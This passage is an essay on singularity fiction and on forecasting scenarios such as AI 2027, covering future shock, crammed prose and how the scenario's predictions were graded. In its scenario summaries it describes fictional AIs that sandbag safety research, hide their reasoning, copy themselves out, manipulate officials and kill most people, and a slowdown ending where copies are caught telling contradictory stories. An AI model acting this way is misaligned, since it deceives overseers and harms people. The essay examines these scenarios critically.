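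But the humans must still spend most of the three days waiting. By Yudkowsky's figures, learning the aliens' psychology, getting online and working out the network takes about 35 minutes of alien time, less than one per cent of the total. If the humans had thought infinitely fast, they would have finished only about half an hour sooner. The delay wouldn't have saved the aliens, who suspected nothing for all three days, but it means the story depends on summary to keep moving. If the chemicals came by next-day delivery, the nine geniuses and their successors waited nearly 170 million years for them, which Yudkowsky covers in half a sentence.

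## How fiction represents complexity and overload

The nine geniuses in "That Alien Message" can spend as many years as they need on each problem. People living through rapid change at ordinary speed are worse off, because many things change at once and they have to act before they understand any of them. In *Future Shock* (1970), the American journalist Alvin Toffler described the resulting distress as a disease. Novelists have since tried to make readers feel a mild form of it.

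### Toffler's disease of change

Toffler coined the term "future shock" in a 1965 magazine article to describe the stress and disorientation people feel when they face too much change in too short a time. He modelled it on culture shock, which travellers feel in a place where yes may mean no and a fixed price turns out to be negotiable. Toffler pointed out that, unlike a traveller, someone whose own society has changed has no familiar culture to return to. He also argued that the rate of change has effects of its own, whatever its direction, which would mean that even a long run of improvements could make people ill.

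His explanation depends on how fast people can process information. A factory worker who presses a button whenever a red block passes on a conveyor belt hardly ever makes a mistake at a reasonable speed. If he has to wait for a yellow block followed by two reds and a green, he must take in more before each decision and starts to fail at a lower speed. If different patterns call for different buttons, he fails at an even lower speed. Rapid change also takes away people's habits. A commuter catches his usual train without thinking, but he has to think about a new job. Novelty increases the number of such decisions, while acceleration leaves less time to make them.

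Toffler listed four ways people try to cope. The Denier insists that nothing has really changed. The Specialist keeps up with one narrow field and ignores the rest, and the Reversionist repeats routines that used to work. The Super-Simplifier seizes on a single idea that seems to explain everything.

People do have a limited capacity to process information, but Toffler's diagnosis goes well beyond that. He cites experiments in which healthy people under time pressure gave word associations more like those of people with schizophrenia. We can infer little from a hurried laboratory test about how decades of social change affect mental health. Toffler also warned that some of his facts were already out of date, and said that this supported his thesis. But one of his examples was professors who had moved to another university, and they would have done that even if society had been changing more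 slowly.

The critic Ted Gioia's *In 1970, Alvin Toffler Predicted the Rise of Future Shock* argues that the exact opposite happened. Gioia also notes that the publisher issued the paperback of *Future Shock* in six colours, which was an odd choice if readers were already sick from novelty.

### A man who changes with the times

Toffler thought little of science fiction as literature but wanted children to read it. In a passage on Goodreads' *Future Shock Quotes* page, he calls it a "mind-stretching force" that teaches the habit of anticipation. According to the blogger John D. Cook, the British novelist John Brunner acknowledges in *The Shockwave Rider* (1975) that the novel derives "in large part" from *Future Shock*.

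Its hero, Nick Haflinger, is a prodigy whom the American government trains for its future elite. He escapes and uses the national computer network to give himself a series of new identities. Andy Johnson explains on his podcast about classic science fiction that Haflinger was passed from family to family as a child, almost as a lifestyle accessory. Many people in the novel live a "plug-in lifestyle", moving easily from place to place. Haflinger thinks his upbringing prepared him for constant change, so Brunner's hero has adapted to the conditions that Toffler expected to make people ill.

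Brunner makes the reader work to follow the story. The government has recaptured Haflinger, and his interrogation alternates with flashbacks. Classics of Science Fiction's *adult science fiction* (2023) says these flashbacks complicate the plot. The reader has to realise that Arthur Lazarus and Sandy Locke are the same man at different times.

In the end Haflinger exposes the secrets of governments and companies by releasing a worm, Brunner's word for a program that spreads itself through a network. This gives more information to a society that already has too much, but it makes sense as a cure because the citizens' main trouble is uncertainty. Cook quotes a warning on the novel's jacket that somebody certainly knows something about its readers that they wanted to hide, and that they have no chance of learning what it is.

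Russell (2026), in *The Shockwave Rider by John Brunner*, agrees with the novelist Pat Cadigan that Brunner saw the future better than Toffler did. Russell's reason is that Toffler predicted the future whereas Brunner imagined it. A novelist also has to give his hero a job, a home and a way to pay for things, so Brunner had to work out how different changes would affect one another, while Toffler could discuss them in separate chapters.

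### Collage in *Stand on Zanzibar*

Brunner had tried a more ambitious form in *Stand on Zanzibar* (1968), a novel about an overpopulated world in 2010. Black Gate's *Disasterville U.S.A* (2017) compares the novel's "snapshot style" to John Dos Passos's *U.S.A.* trilogy of the 1930s. Dos Passos tells the stories of twelve Americans and interrupts them with newspaper headlines, snatches of popular songs, short biographies of famous people and passages of private memory.

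Brunner adapts this mixture to an invented world. Some chapters carry the main plot, some follow minor characters for a few pages, some supply documents and background, and some jumble together advertisements, news and scraps of conversation. The main plot follows two New Yorkers who share a flat. Norman House works for a corporation that plans to develop a poor African country. Donald Hogan is a synthesist, a title Peter Watts later gave the interpreter in *Blindsight*. The government pays Hogan to read in many fields and notice connections that specialists miss. Then it sends him to Asia as a spy while House goes to Africa, and neither knows what the other is finding out.

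Collage can represent complexity because the possible connections multiply faster than the fragments. Among *n* fragments there are

*n*(*n* − 1)/2

pairs. Ten fragments make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, so when the number of fragments doubles, the number of possible connections more than quadruples. Even a synthesist couldn't check them all.

Readers of *Stand on Zanzibar* see all the fragments, while each character sees a few at most. Readers may not grasp how the fragments fit together, but they always know more than Hogan does. Collage is also fairly easy to read, since a headline makes sense alone and readers can skip a few and still follow the plot.

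### Crammed prose

Crammed prose gives the reader less help than prose that puts each new thing in a separate fragment, because the writer packs several into one sentence without defining them. In *Mirrorshades*, an anthology of the cyberpunk movement, Sterling (1986) wrote that cyberpunk favoured crammed prose and described its "rapid, dizzying bursts of novel information". He compared the effect to a hard-rock wall of sound.

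Bruce Sterling had done this himself in *Schismatrix* (1985). Its hero, Abelard Lindsay, lives for well over a century among colonies scattered across the solar system. The Shaper faction redesigns people through genetics and training, while the Mechanists prefer artificial limbs and software. *Strange Horizons* quotes a line in which new ways of life "beckon from every circuit and test tube". Lindsay survives much as Haflinger does, by taking up a new role whenever the old one fails.

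Stross took the technique further. lethargic_man, a blogger who had read the stories in draft, wrote in 2005 that *Accelerando* uses Sterling's crammed prose "only more so", and sometimes sums up another author's entire story in a sentence. Sterling, reviewing his own *Schismatrix* under the name Vincent Omniaveritas, had said that it boiled the weak beer of space opera down to whiskey. The blogger quotes Stross adapting this line to say that *Accelerando* took the thin beer of cyberpunk and methylated it. Methylated spirits are poisonous, and Stross admits that the result isn't necessarily good for the consumer.

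The technique works best when familiar verbs explain unfamiliar nouns. In "Lobsters", the first chapter of *Accelerando*, an advertisement "sneaks through" Manfred Macx's "junkbuster proxy" and flashes across his glasses until a "phage process" kills it. Few readers will know that a phage is a virus that attacks bacteria, but "sneaks" and "kills" are enough to show that Manfred's software blocks advertisements and that this one got past it.

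### The news in "Lobsters"

Early in the chapter, Manfred catches up on the news through his glasses as he walks to a party in Amsterdam. In one paragraph of about 210 words, Stross reports ten separate developments, or eleven if the break-up of Microsoft is counted separately. They fall into three groups, based on how much of them the reader can understand at that point.

| Development | For the reader | Why |
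|---|---|---|
| A united Europe regulates the curve of bananas | Explained | The joke is complete |
| NASA still can't put a man on the moon | Explained | Plain statement |
| Russia re-elects its communist government | Explained | Plain statement |
| Microsoft's successors, the "Baby Bills", dodge tax by constantly swapping subsidiaries | Explained | The next sentence describes the trick |
| A "war on fundamentalism" continues | Inferable | It resembles the war on terror |
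| People burn genetically modified cocoa in Belize | Inferable | Probably a protest against the crop |
| The Chinese expect "the second coming of Mao" | Inferable | "Rehabilitation" is a term for restoring a disgraced leader |
| There has been a disaster at Three Gorges | Inferable | A huge dam stands there |
| People burn books in Georgia | Opaque | It could be the country or the American state |
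| Researchers in San Diego upload lobsters | Opaque | Stross gives the method but no purpose |

The lobsters are the item that matters, but they come third in the paragraph and get only 19 words, fewer than the bananas and about a quarter as many as the Baby Bills. Stross places them between Manfred's boredom with the Middle East and the grim joke about cocoa and books. He also describes the research so precisely that it sounds minor. The scientists start with the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about thirty nerve cells that works a lobster's stomach, and copy it one neuron at a time. A reader could easily take this for an odd item used to fill a newspaper column, since the story's title is the only strong hint that the lobsters are important.

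Shortly before the news, a caller with a thick Russian accent tells Manfred that it is a KGB AI that taught itself English from *Teletubbies* and *Sesame Street* and wants to defect. Manfred takes it for a relic of the Cold War and throws the phone into a canal. Ten pages after the news, the caller explains that it is a group of uploaded spiny lobsters who have escaped from a laboratory and want to get away from humans. The plot depends on one of the 55 possible pairs among eleven fragments, the phone call and the ten news items.

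Toffler's factory worker at least knew which pattern to watch for. Stross's reader sees the blocks go by without having received the instructions.

Manfred misses the connection too, although he makes his living by noticing connections. A friend of lethargic_man's called Manfred one of the synthesists from *Stand on Zanzibar* "on speed". Stross writes that Manfred's work is "a constant burn of future shock", because he has to absorb more than a megabyte of text a day, besides sound and video, to stay current. A megabyte is about 170,000 words, which would take an ordinary reader around eleven hours. Manfred's glasses and software agents help, but on his second morning in Amsterdam he is six hours behind. When the caller finally identifies itself, he realises he should have looked into who he was dealing with.

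He copes in ways that Toffler would have recognised. He always eats the same breakfast, so he doesn't have to choose one. He is also something of a Super-Simplifier. At the party, he announces that the space business can solve its troubles by dismantling the moon and Mars and turning them into computers.

### Confusion as an effect and as an excuse

Readers who defend crammed prose say that the confusion puts them in the same position as the characters. The news in "Lobsters" supports this, since Manfred and the reader have the same facts and overlook the same one. But elsewhere in the chapter, the reader is often confused when Manfred isn't. When he realises that he is about to be "slashdotted", he knows what will happen. Slashdot was a technology news site whose readers could crash a smaller site by all visiting it at once. A reader who has never heard of Slashdot is only missing a definition,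 so their confusion doesn't show them how it feels to live in Manfred's world.

That reader is more like the lobsters, which have no ancestral experience to help them understand the internet and feel "profoundly out of their depth" among advertisements for cat food.

How much readers need to know beforehand depends partly on when they read the book. Somebody told lethargic_man that only devoted followers of Slashdot could understand *Accelerando*. He replied that science fiction and some science news had been enough for him, though he also offered to suggest two or three novels to read first. Other readers compiled a glossary, the *Accelerando Technical Companion*, on Wikibooks. A glossary can explain the ganglion, and it is more useful now that fewer people remember Slashdot. But it can't produce the effect that the defenders value, because a first-time reader of the news paragraph lacks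 a sense of which item matters.

Critics complain instead that the jargon covers up thin characters. Glenn (2022), in *HADRON AGE SF (42)*, listed the novel among the best science fiction adventures but called its first three stories knotty and jargon-heavy. A much harsher review of Stross, published on the blog The Stone City in August 2005, read the characters as allegories, with Manfred standing for human innovation and his ex-fiancée Pamela for social and biological conservatism. The reviewer compared reading the book to visiting an art museum with a Labrador whose tail keeps hitting the exhibits, and thought Stross wrote too shallowly to explore the book's ideas or even notice them.

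The quarrel between Manfred and Pamela over breakfast partly bears this out, because each delivers a speech that could have come from a debate. Manfred talks about aliens who have turned most of a galaxy into computers, while Pamela, who works for the tax authorities, talks about the budget deficit. But Pamela has the stronger argument. She says that in ten years three people in ten will have retired or lost their work to technology, and that Manfred's gifts to strangers do nothing for them. She can also see that his enthusiasm makes him hard to follow. When he baffles an investor by asking for time on a deep-space transmitter, she suggests that he explain why he wants it, and in his next speech he tells them about the lobsters. Pamela does more here than an allegory of conservatism would need to, because her suggestion gets the reader an explanation that the crammed prose had left out.

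Critics have made similar complaints about other writers of this school. A reviewer in Strange Horizons found William Gibson's first novel gorgeous and exciting but felt no pity or terror. The SF Encyclopedia's *Sterling, Bruce* entry calls the plot of his *Distraction* (1998) much less interesting than its portrait of a fragmented America. This may be a reasonable trade-off in a book about overload, because readers have limited attention, and if they use it to work out what things are, they have less left for the characters.

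Pawel Frelik defends thin characters more boldly in his Los Angeles Review of Books review of *The Rapture of the Nerds* (2012), a comedy by Stross and Cory Doctorow. Its hero is a Welsh potter who hates technology and ends up inside a computer, where he can adjust his moods and abilities with sliders. Frelik calls the psychology pretty thin but is confident that Stross and Doctorow meant it to be. He suggests that emotional depth and serious conflict may no longer drive a story in a world where people can reset their personalities. But this defence would excuse any flat character in any book about posthumans. It also doesn't fit "Lobsters", where Manfred still has a body, a hangover and parents who disapprove of him.

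### A present too volatile to extrapolate

Gibson set all his previous solo novels in the future, but *Pattern Recognition* (2003) takes place in 2002. Its heroine, Cayce Pollard, is so sensitive to logos that some of them make her ill, and companies pay her to judge new ones. She also belongs to an online group that studies mysterious film clips that someone is releasing anonymously. The advertising magnate Hubertus Bigend hires her to find their maker.

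The members of the group can't agree whether the clips belong to a single film. The more fragments people have, the more false patterns they will find. If any two unrelated fragments have a one in twenty chance of seeming connected, ten fragments, which form 45 pairs, would produce about two false connections on average. A hundred fragments form 4,950 pairs and would produce nearly 250. Cayce therefore risks seeing a connection that isn't there, whereas Manfred overlooked a real one among too many fragments.

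In William Gibson's novel *Pattern Recognition* (2003), Bigend tells Cayce that earlier generations could imagine a future because their present lasted long enough to build on. "We have no future because our present is too volatile," he says, and all that remains is managing risk from moment to moment. In "Stories about the Future", a 2006 essay in *Science Fiction Studies*, the critic Veronica Hollinger took the novel as a sign that science fiction can no longer rely on extrapolation, because the present has become as changeable and strange as the genre's futures.

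This difficulty is separate from Vinge's opaque wall. As Frelik says, beyond a singularity each vision becomes as good as any other, but extrapolation can still work before it. On Bigend's view, extrapolation fails from the start, even without superhuman minds. For example, something that grows at 2% a year will grow by about 81% in thirty years, while at 3% it will grow by about 143%. An author who can't tell which rate applies, or whether it will last until the book comes out, can't say much about the world in thirty years.

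Toffler complained in 1970 that writers had "a harder and harder time keeping up with reality", but Brunner went on to write a novel in which readers still recognise their own world. Perhaps a volatile present only limits how far ahead a writer can extrapolate. In 2005, lethargic_man thought the world had moved in almost a straight line toward Manfred's since he first read "Lobsters" in 1999. Six years is a short test, though, and the predictions in the story's news paragraph have a mixed record. The Baby Bills were out of date almost at once, because an American appeals court threw out the order to break up Microsoft in June 2001, the month the story appeared. Russia's communists never returned to power, but, as Stross expected, NASA has not landed anyone on the moon since 1972.

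## Scenarios written to forecast advanced AI

A scenario is a story-like account of a possible future, with dates, written to inform forecasts or decisions. A wrong date matters more in a scenario than in fiction. Stross lost little when the Baby Bills in "Lobsters" went out of date, because he had written a story and hadn't asked anyone to plan around it. Scenario writers give dates and quantities that readers can check later, and they usually claim some degree of probability for what they describe.

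The main example is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander published online in April 2025. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI because he thought it was acting recklessly, and Lifland had an excellent record in forecasting competitions. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) called it a "detailed fictional scenario", but the team said it was aiming for predictive accuracy.

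When the team published AI 2027, they considered 2027 the most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, but their median dates were somewhat later. The title is therefore not a firm prediction. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, and spreads the rest thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the forecaster sees an 80% chance that AGI won't arrive that year. The median, the date by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, falls in 2029.

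### How *AI 2027* works

The team wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and did it again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play companies, governments and AIs and decide what each would do next, and collected comments from more than 100 readers. Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote the text to make it engaging.

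For 2025 and 2026, *AI 2027* mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. After that, it assumes that AI will speed up AI research, and it warns that this part is much less certain. The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that represents whichever American company is ahead. A multiplier describes how much AI speeds up OpenBrain's progress. If the multiplier is 1.5, the company's algorithms improve as much in one week with AI as they would in a week and a half without it.

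| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's best AI | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1, a useful coder that needs careful management | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2, almost as good as the top human research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, better than any human at coding | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, now doing most of the research | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, better than any human at AI research | 50 |

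Readers can check some of these numbers against each other. The team assumes that better algorithms provide about half of AI progress and more computing power provides the rest. In June, algorithms improve ten times as fast as usual while computing power grows at its normal rate, so overall progress should be (10 + 1)/2, or 5.5, times as fast, which is close to the team's figure of about five. By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 each think about 50 times as fast as a person, but research as a whole is only 50 times as fast because the copies have to wait for computers to run their experiments.

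In *AI 2027*, China steals Agent-2 in February 2027, and the leading Chinese company then stays close enough to OpenBrain to give it a reason not to stop. OpenBrain trains Agent-4 mainly to succeed at difficult tasks, and can reward honesty only where it can tell honest answers from ones that merely look honest. Agent-4 therefore develops its own aims, such as continuing its research and gaining influence. It plans to make its successor loyal to itself, and deliberately does poor work on any research that might expose it.

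The older Agent-3 notices that Agent-4 does better at some of this research when someone adds random noise to its network, as if Agent-4 had been doing the work badly on purpose. In October, a whistleblower gives the evidence to the *New York Times*. A committee of company executives and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story splits in two at that point.

In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which wins politicians' trust through ordinary but extremely skilled lobbying. American and Chinese AIs persuade their governments to arm against each other, then arrange a peace in which a joint successor replaces both systems. The successor shares the AIs' goals rather than their owners'. In mid-2030, it decides that people are in the way of its factories and kills almost everyone with engineered diseases. By 2035,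 its machines are turning planetary material into rings of satellites around the sun, much as the Vile Offspring do in *Accelerando*.

In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts the link that lets Agent-4's copies share their thoughts and brings in outside researchers, who question the copies separately, catch them telling contradictory stories and shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement reasons in English that people can read, which makes it less capable but much harder to misuse in secret. Humans stay in control, but only ten to twenty executives and officials hold that power. The team prefers slowing down to racing, but doesn't recommend everything in this ending.

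### Grading the forecast

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that Kokotajlo runs, published its first assessment of the scenario's predictions, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). Progress on quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted, and most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. The team acknowledged that some of the predictions without numbers were easy because they had already come true when the scenario was published.

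| Prediction | In *AI 2027* | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leader's advantage over American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The worst of these misses was on the coding test, where scores started at 72% and rose by less than a fifth of the predicted amount. Flaws in the test may partly explain this, since OpenAI reported in February 2026 that many of the problems its models failed had faulty checks that rejected correct answers.

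The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the fifteen predictions are about computing power, so the team averaged within each category first to keep computing power from dominating, and got 58% to 66%. A plain average of all fifteen is 75%, and the median is 84%.

In the scenario, takeoff lasts all of 2027, starting about 21 months after publication and ending after about 32. Dividing both figures by the pace, 0.65, gives 32 and 49 months, which puts takeoff between December 2027 and May 2029. The team then allowed for slower growth in computing power and moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

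In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the grade to between 70% and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had also stopped counting some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, which may account for part of the improvement. They marked one whole episode as a miss, in which China merges its AI projects under state control in mid-2026, because they saw no sign that this had happened. A pace expressed as a percentage is a poor measure of this kind of error, because a country that hasn't done something by a given date may do it later or never.

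The newest assessment came out on November 10, five days after METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that if METR is right, AI is now speeding up AI progress by a factor of about 1.7, which is five months ahead of the scenario. This comparison covers only one measure, not the whole scenario. In August, AI's contribution to research had been among the measures furthest behind schedule. Progress may have sped up since then, but the earlier estimates may also have been poor, and METR's own figure is very uncertain.

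By early 2026, Kokotajlo had pushed his median forecast for fully automated coding back to 2029. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought it forward to mid-2028. All three now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo as "scared, sad, and angry". In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi, who also takes the danger seriously, puts the chance of this at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are treating a possibility as the baseline.

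Ramez Naam thinks the forecasts have gone wrong in a more basic way. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares them with data on how people use AI inside OpenAI and Google. The measure is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete with 80% reliability. Between June and October, this length grew far more slowly at OpenAI than *AI 2027* forecast, and the gap was widening. Naam blames the benchmarks rather than the forecasters, who had no workplace data when they wrote. The benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real research is messy.

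Naam and METR could both be right. METR measured progress on well-specified tests, the kind Naam distrusts, and Naam had little data from Anthropic, the company METR examined. AI could be improving quickly at tasks with clear answers and still fail at much of a researcher's ordinary work. Outsiders would need the evidence that Anthropic redacted to settle this. A sceptic quoted by Mother Jones complained that METR's report "is missing too much".

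### Other scenarios

Kokotajlo had tried the same method in August 2021, in a post called "What 2026 Looks Like". He wrote a history of 2022, assumed it was true, wrote 2023 on that basis and continued year by year to 2026. *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander's 2025 announcement of the newer scenario, compares the 2021 post with what happened. The post holds up well for something written more than a year before ChatGPT. Kokotajlo expected training runs costing over $100 million, models that reason by writing out intermediate steps, and sweeping American restrictions on chip exports, which came in October 2022.

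He was too cautious about AI's progress at the board game Diplomacy, in which players negotiate and betray one another. He expected AI to match human experts in 2025, but in November 2022 Meta announced a system that had ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league. He was too worried about propaganda, which in his scenario helps split the internet into hostile ideological territories. A member of the *AI 2027* team has since conceded that AI propaganda has been less effective than people feared.

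This record is a good reason to read Kokotajlo's next scenario, but a weaker reason to believe it. People still discuss the 2021 post because it did well. If twenty people each publish a scenario with a 5% chance of looking prescient, the chance that at least one of them will is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Luck alone doesn't easily explain several separate successes, but none of those successes tested his predictions about what will happen once AI can do research by itself.

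In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine a company called Galvanic that sets its new AI, Sable, to work overnight on hard mathematical problems. Sable hides some of its reasoning from its makers, gets copies of itself onto other computers and manipulates people into helping it. Later it releases a disease that causes many kinds of cancer. Governments then hand over more and more computers so that AI can design treatments, which gives Sable the computing power it needs to become superintelligent.

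Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that events will follow the Sable story. They think the outcome is easy to predict but the route to it is hard to predict, as in a chess game against Deep Blue. A missed date therefore wouldn't count against them, and readers have few predictions to check as events unfold. The story illustrates an argument they make elsewhere in the book, and it gives readers who reject that argument no further reason to accept it.

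In July 2026, Kokotajlo's group published another scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, as a recommendation. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, forcing AI companies to be more open, and spreading power among more companies and countries. The Turkish newspaper Sözcü, in *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, adds that governments would tax the income from automation and make annual payments to people who lost their jobs. Governments might ignore the plan even if it is sound, so readers have to judge whether each measure would have the effect the group claims.

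### Why write a forecast as a story?

Kokotajlo's team compares its work to the war games in which the American military plays out a conflict over Taiwan. Nobody expects the real war to follow the game, but the players learn which questions they had forgotten to ask. The general claim that a misaligned AI, one with goals its makers didn't intend, might take over doesn't explain how it would get from a guarded data centre to control of a country, but anyone writing the story has to. The team's explanation was that Agent-5 wouldn't need hypnotic powers of persuasion, because officials would already want to believe it was safe and its advice would be very good. Readers can dispute a specific explanation like this more easily than the general claim.

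Publishing a scenario also commits people to predictions. The team wrote that "sticking our necks out" and encouraging others to disagree in public would make it possible to see years later who was right. They offered prizes for rival scenarios. At least one sceptic responded with public predictions. *My AI Predictions for 2027* predicts, among other things, that AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself.

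Policy writers could use the same test. In October 2025, the AI Futures Project proposed that people with a plan for AI work through concrete scenarios to see how well it would work. For example, a plan may depend on a regulator noticing a dangerous model in time, and anyone writing a dated scenario has to specify the week when that happens.

### The cost of every added detail

The details that make a scenario useful also make it less likely to come true. If a scenario has ten steps, and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the probability of the whole scenario is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A reader who finds every step convincing may wrongly conclude that the whole scenario is likely.

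The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in a 1983 paper that professional forecasters can make a related mistake, the conjunction fallacy, which is judging two events together as more likely than one of them alone. They questioned 115 analysts at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations sometime in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended.

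An invasion followed by a suspension cannot be more likely than a suspension, because it includes a suspension. But the analysts gave the two events together an average probability of 0.47%, against 0.14% for the suspension alone. These averages are geometric means, which limit the effect of a few very high answers. The difference was smaller for a similar question about American oil consumption. Analysts gave a 30% fall in consumption a probability of 0.22%, and the same fall with a dramatic rise in oil prices 0.36%. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that the gap was smaller because a large fall in consumption already brings a price rise to mind.

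Nobody in the experiment saw both versions, so no analyst contradicted himself. The invasion probably gave one group a reason for the break in relations that the other group hadn't thought of. A scenario can suggest such a reason without misleading readers. After reading about Poland, an analyst might sensibly raise her estimate for a suspension from any cause, as long as it stays at least as high as her estimate for an invasion and a suspension together.

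In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky warned against treating fiction as evidence, as people do when they ask whether AI will turn out like *The Matrix*. The film's writers chose what happens for their own purposes, but viewers remember it much as they would remember a real case, and start their thinking from it. A storyteller must also settle on one outcome where a forecaster would give a range. Yudkowsky parodied a story told in ranges with a space adventure whose narrator keeps giving percentages for what might have happened. By this standard, Agent-4's treachery is not evidence of whether real AIs will deceive their makers. Any evidence has to come from experiments and the research the team published alongside the story.

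In a 2002 paper on human extinction, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "good-story bias". If films and novels shape our sense of what is realistic, we will overestimate the likelihood of futures that would make a good film. He pointed out that hardly anyone makes films in which humanity dies out without warning and nothing replaces it. *AI 2027* has spies, a whistleblower and a decisive vote that one person could have tied, and a professional writer improved it. A scenario in which AI got a little better each year and no such vote was needed would have found fewer readers. This is a reason to be suspicious of the plot, but dramatic events aren't necessarily unlikely, and the real attack on Hugging Face also sounded like fiction.

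Lifland responds to the worry about detail by saying that the team knowingly accepted a less likely story in exchange for a more detailed one. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, he said that they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. Vague claims are more likely to be true, but he thinks working through a specific hypothesis is valuable even if it is unlikely. The team had also said from the start that it was depicting one of many possible futures, and it had explored other branches.

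This answer is fair but incomplete. An outcome can also be much more likely than any single route to it. If thirty different stories each have a 2% chance and all end with AI taking control, the chance of that outcome is 60%. But *AI 2027* describes only one such route in full, and readers can't tell from the story how many others there are or how likely they are.

The team also uses the scenario to measure progress, checking how far along its timeline the world is and adjusting their forecasts accordingly. This works even if many details are wrong, as long as events go in roughly the same direction. But a good match so far is only weak evidence about takeoff. The team drew 2025 and 2026 largely by extending trends, and someone who expected those trends to continue and then flatten would have written almost the same two years. The match therefore can't favour either theory, just as the empty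 Earth in *Marooned in Realtime* can't, because both theories predict it equally well.

The most important claims will be tested last. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* noted that the team can grade revenue and test scores rigorously, but that until something goes badly wrong, it can't grade a claim that a model shares its makers' aims. In the race ending, most people are reassured right up to 2030, so even if 2029 seemed to go well, that wouldn't refute the ending.

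### Can anyone forecast the unpredictable?

A dated forecast of the singularity looks contradictory if the singularity is by definition a period that nobody can predict. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper attacked historicism, the belief that history follows laws that can be used to predict its course. He argued that nobody can predict the future course of history, because it depends heavily on the growth of knowledge and we can't know today what we will discover only tomorrow.

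Popper still allowed for some forecasts. A prophecy, in his sense, is a forecast of something people can't prevent, such as a typhoon. A technological prediction is a forecast of what will happen if people act in a certain way, for example that a shelter must have a particular kind of wall to survive the typhoon. In *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity*, the philosopher Mark Silcox places speculation about the singularity on the border between the two. People would bring the singularity about through their own ingenuity, but it is also supposed to reveal permanent limits on human reason.

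Predicting when forecasts will fail is different from predicting what happens afterward, so the contradiction is weaker than it looks. Meteorologists can't predict the weather on a particular day three months away, but they can estimate how many days ahead their forecasts stay useful. Similarly, a forecaster might give a date for superhuman AI without claiming to know what it would do.

*AI 2027* mostly fits Popper's argument about knowledge. The particular breakthroughs it names for March 2027 extend ideas that researchers had already published, such as letting a model reason in long lists of numbers instead of words. For November, it predicts a discovery that nobody had made. Agent-4 works out how its own network thinks and rewrites much of it as readable, though very long, code, and the result is Agent-5. The scenario suggests how Agent-4 might get there, by starting with tiny models and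 scaling up whatever works, and why the new design would be more capable. But it can't specify the code, because that would require having already made the discovery. The scenario's dates depend less on any one breakthrough than on how fast breakthroughs come. A forecaster can estimate that rate without knowing what the discoveries will be, as people did for decades with computer chips, but the rate may change when good ideas become scarce.

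The team has also moved from prophecy toward technological prediction. The two endings describe what might follow from two decisions, and *AI 2040* resembles instructions for preparing for advanced AI. Since August 2026, the group's forecasts have explicitly assumed that AI development proceeds as fast as technically feasible. This assumption makes the claims clearer but harder to check, because if governments slow the companies down, nobody will find out what would have happened otherwise.

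None of this helps a forecaster see much beyond the arrival of superior minds. For that period, Silcox turns to Iain M. Banks's novels, which are largely about a comfortable civilisation run by machines far cleverer than people, and to Bruce Sterling's story "The Beautiful and the Sublime". He concludes that imagining human life beside such machines requires even more doubt than Popper had about our ability to understand our own history. Kokotajlo's team come close to admitting this in the October 2027 section of their story, which goes on to cover another eight years, when they compare their task to guessing the moves of a much better chess player.

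## How singularity fiction has influenced AI researchers and their critics

*AI 2027* is written for people who make decisions about AI. Vinge and Stross wrote for science fiction readers, who include many AI researchers. Novels could have influenced the field by giving it words, leading people to work on particular problems, or changing what the public expects of AI. Anyone can look up where a word first appeared in print, but it is much harder to show that a researcher would have chosen different work, or that voters would have held different opinions, if nobody had written the books.

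### Words from fiction

In 1982, John Shoch and Jon Hupp of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto described programs that copied themselves onto idle computers across a network. They called the programs worms and credited John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider*, whose hero releases one, though they said Brunner's version was far beyond what they could build. Brunner's novel supplied the name, but engineers had already begun to write programs of this general kind. In 1971, before the novel was published, an engineer called Bob Thomas wrote Creeper, which moved from machine to machine.

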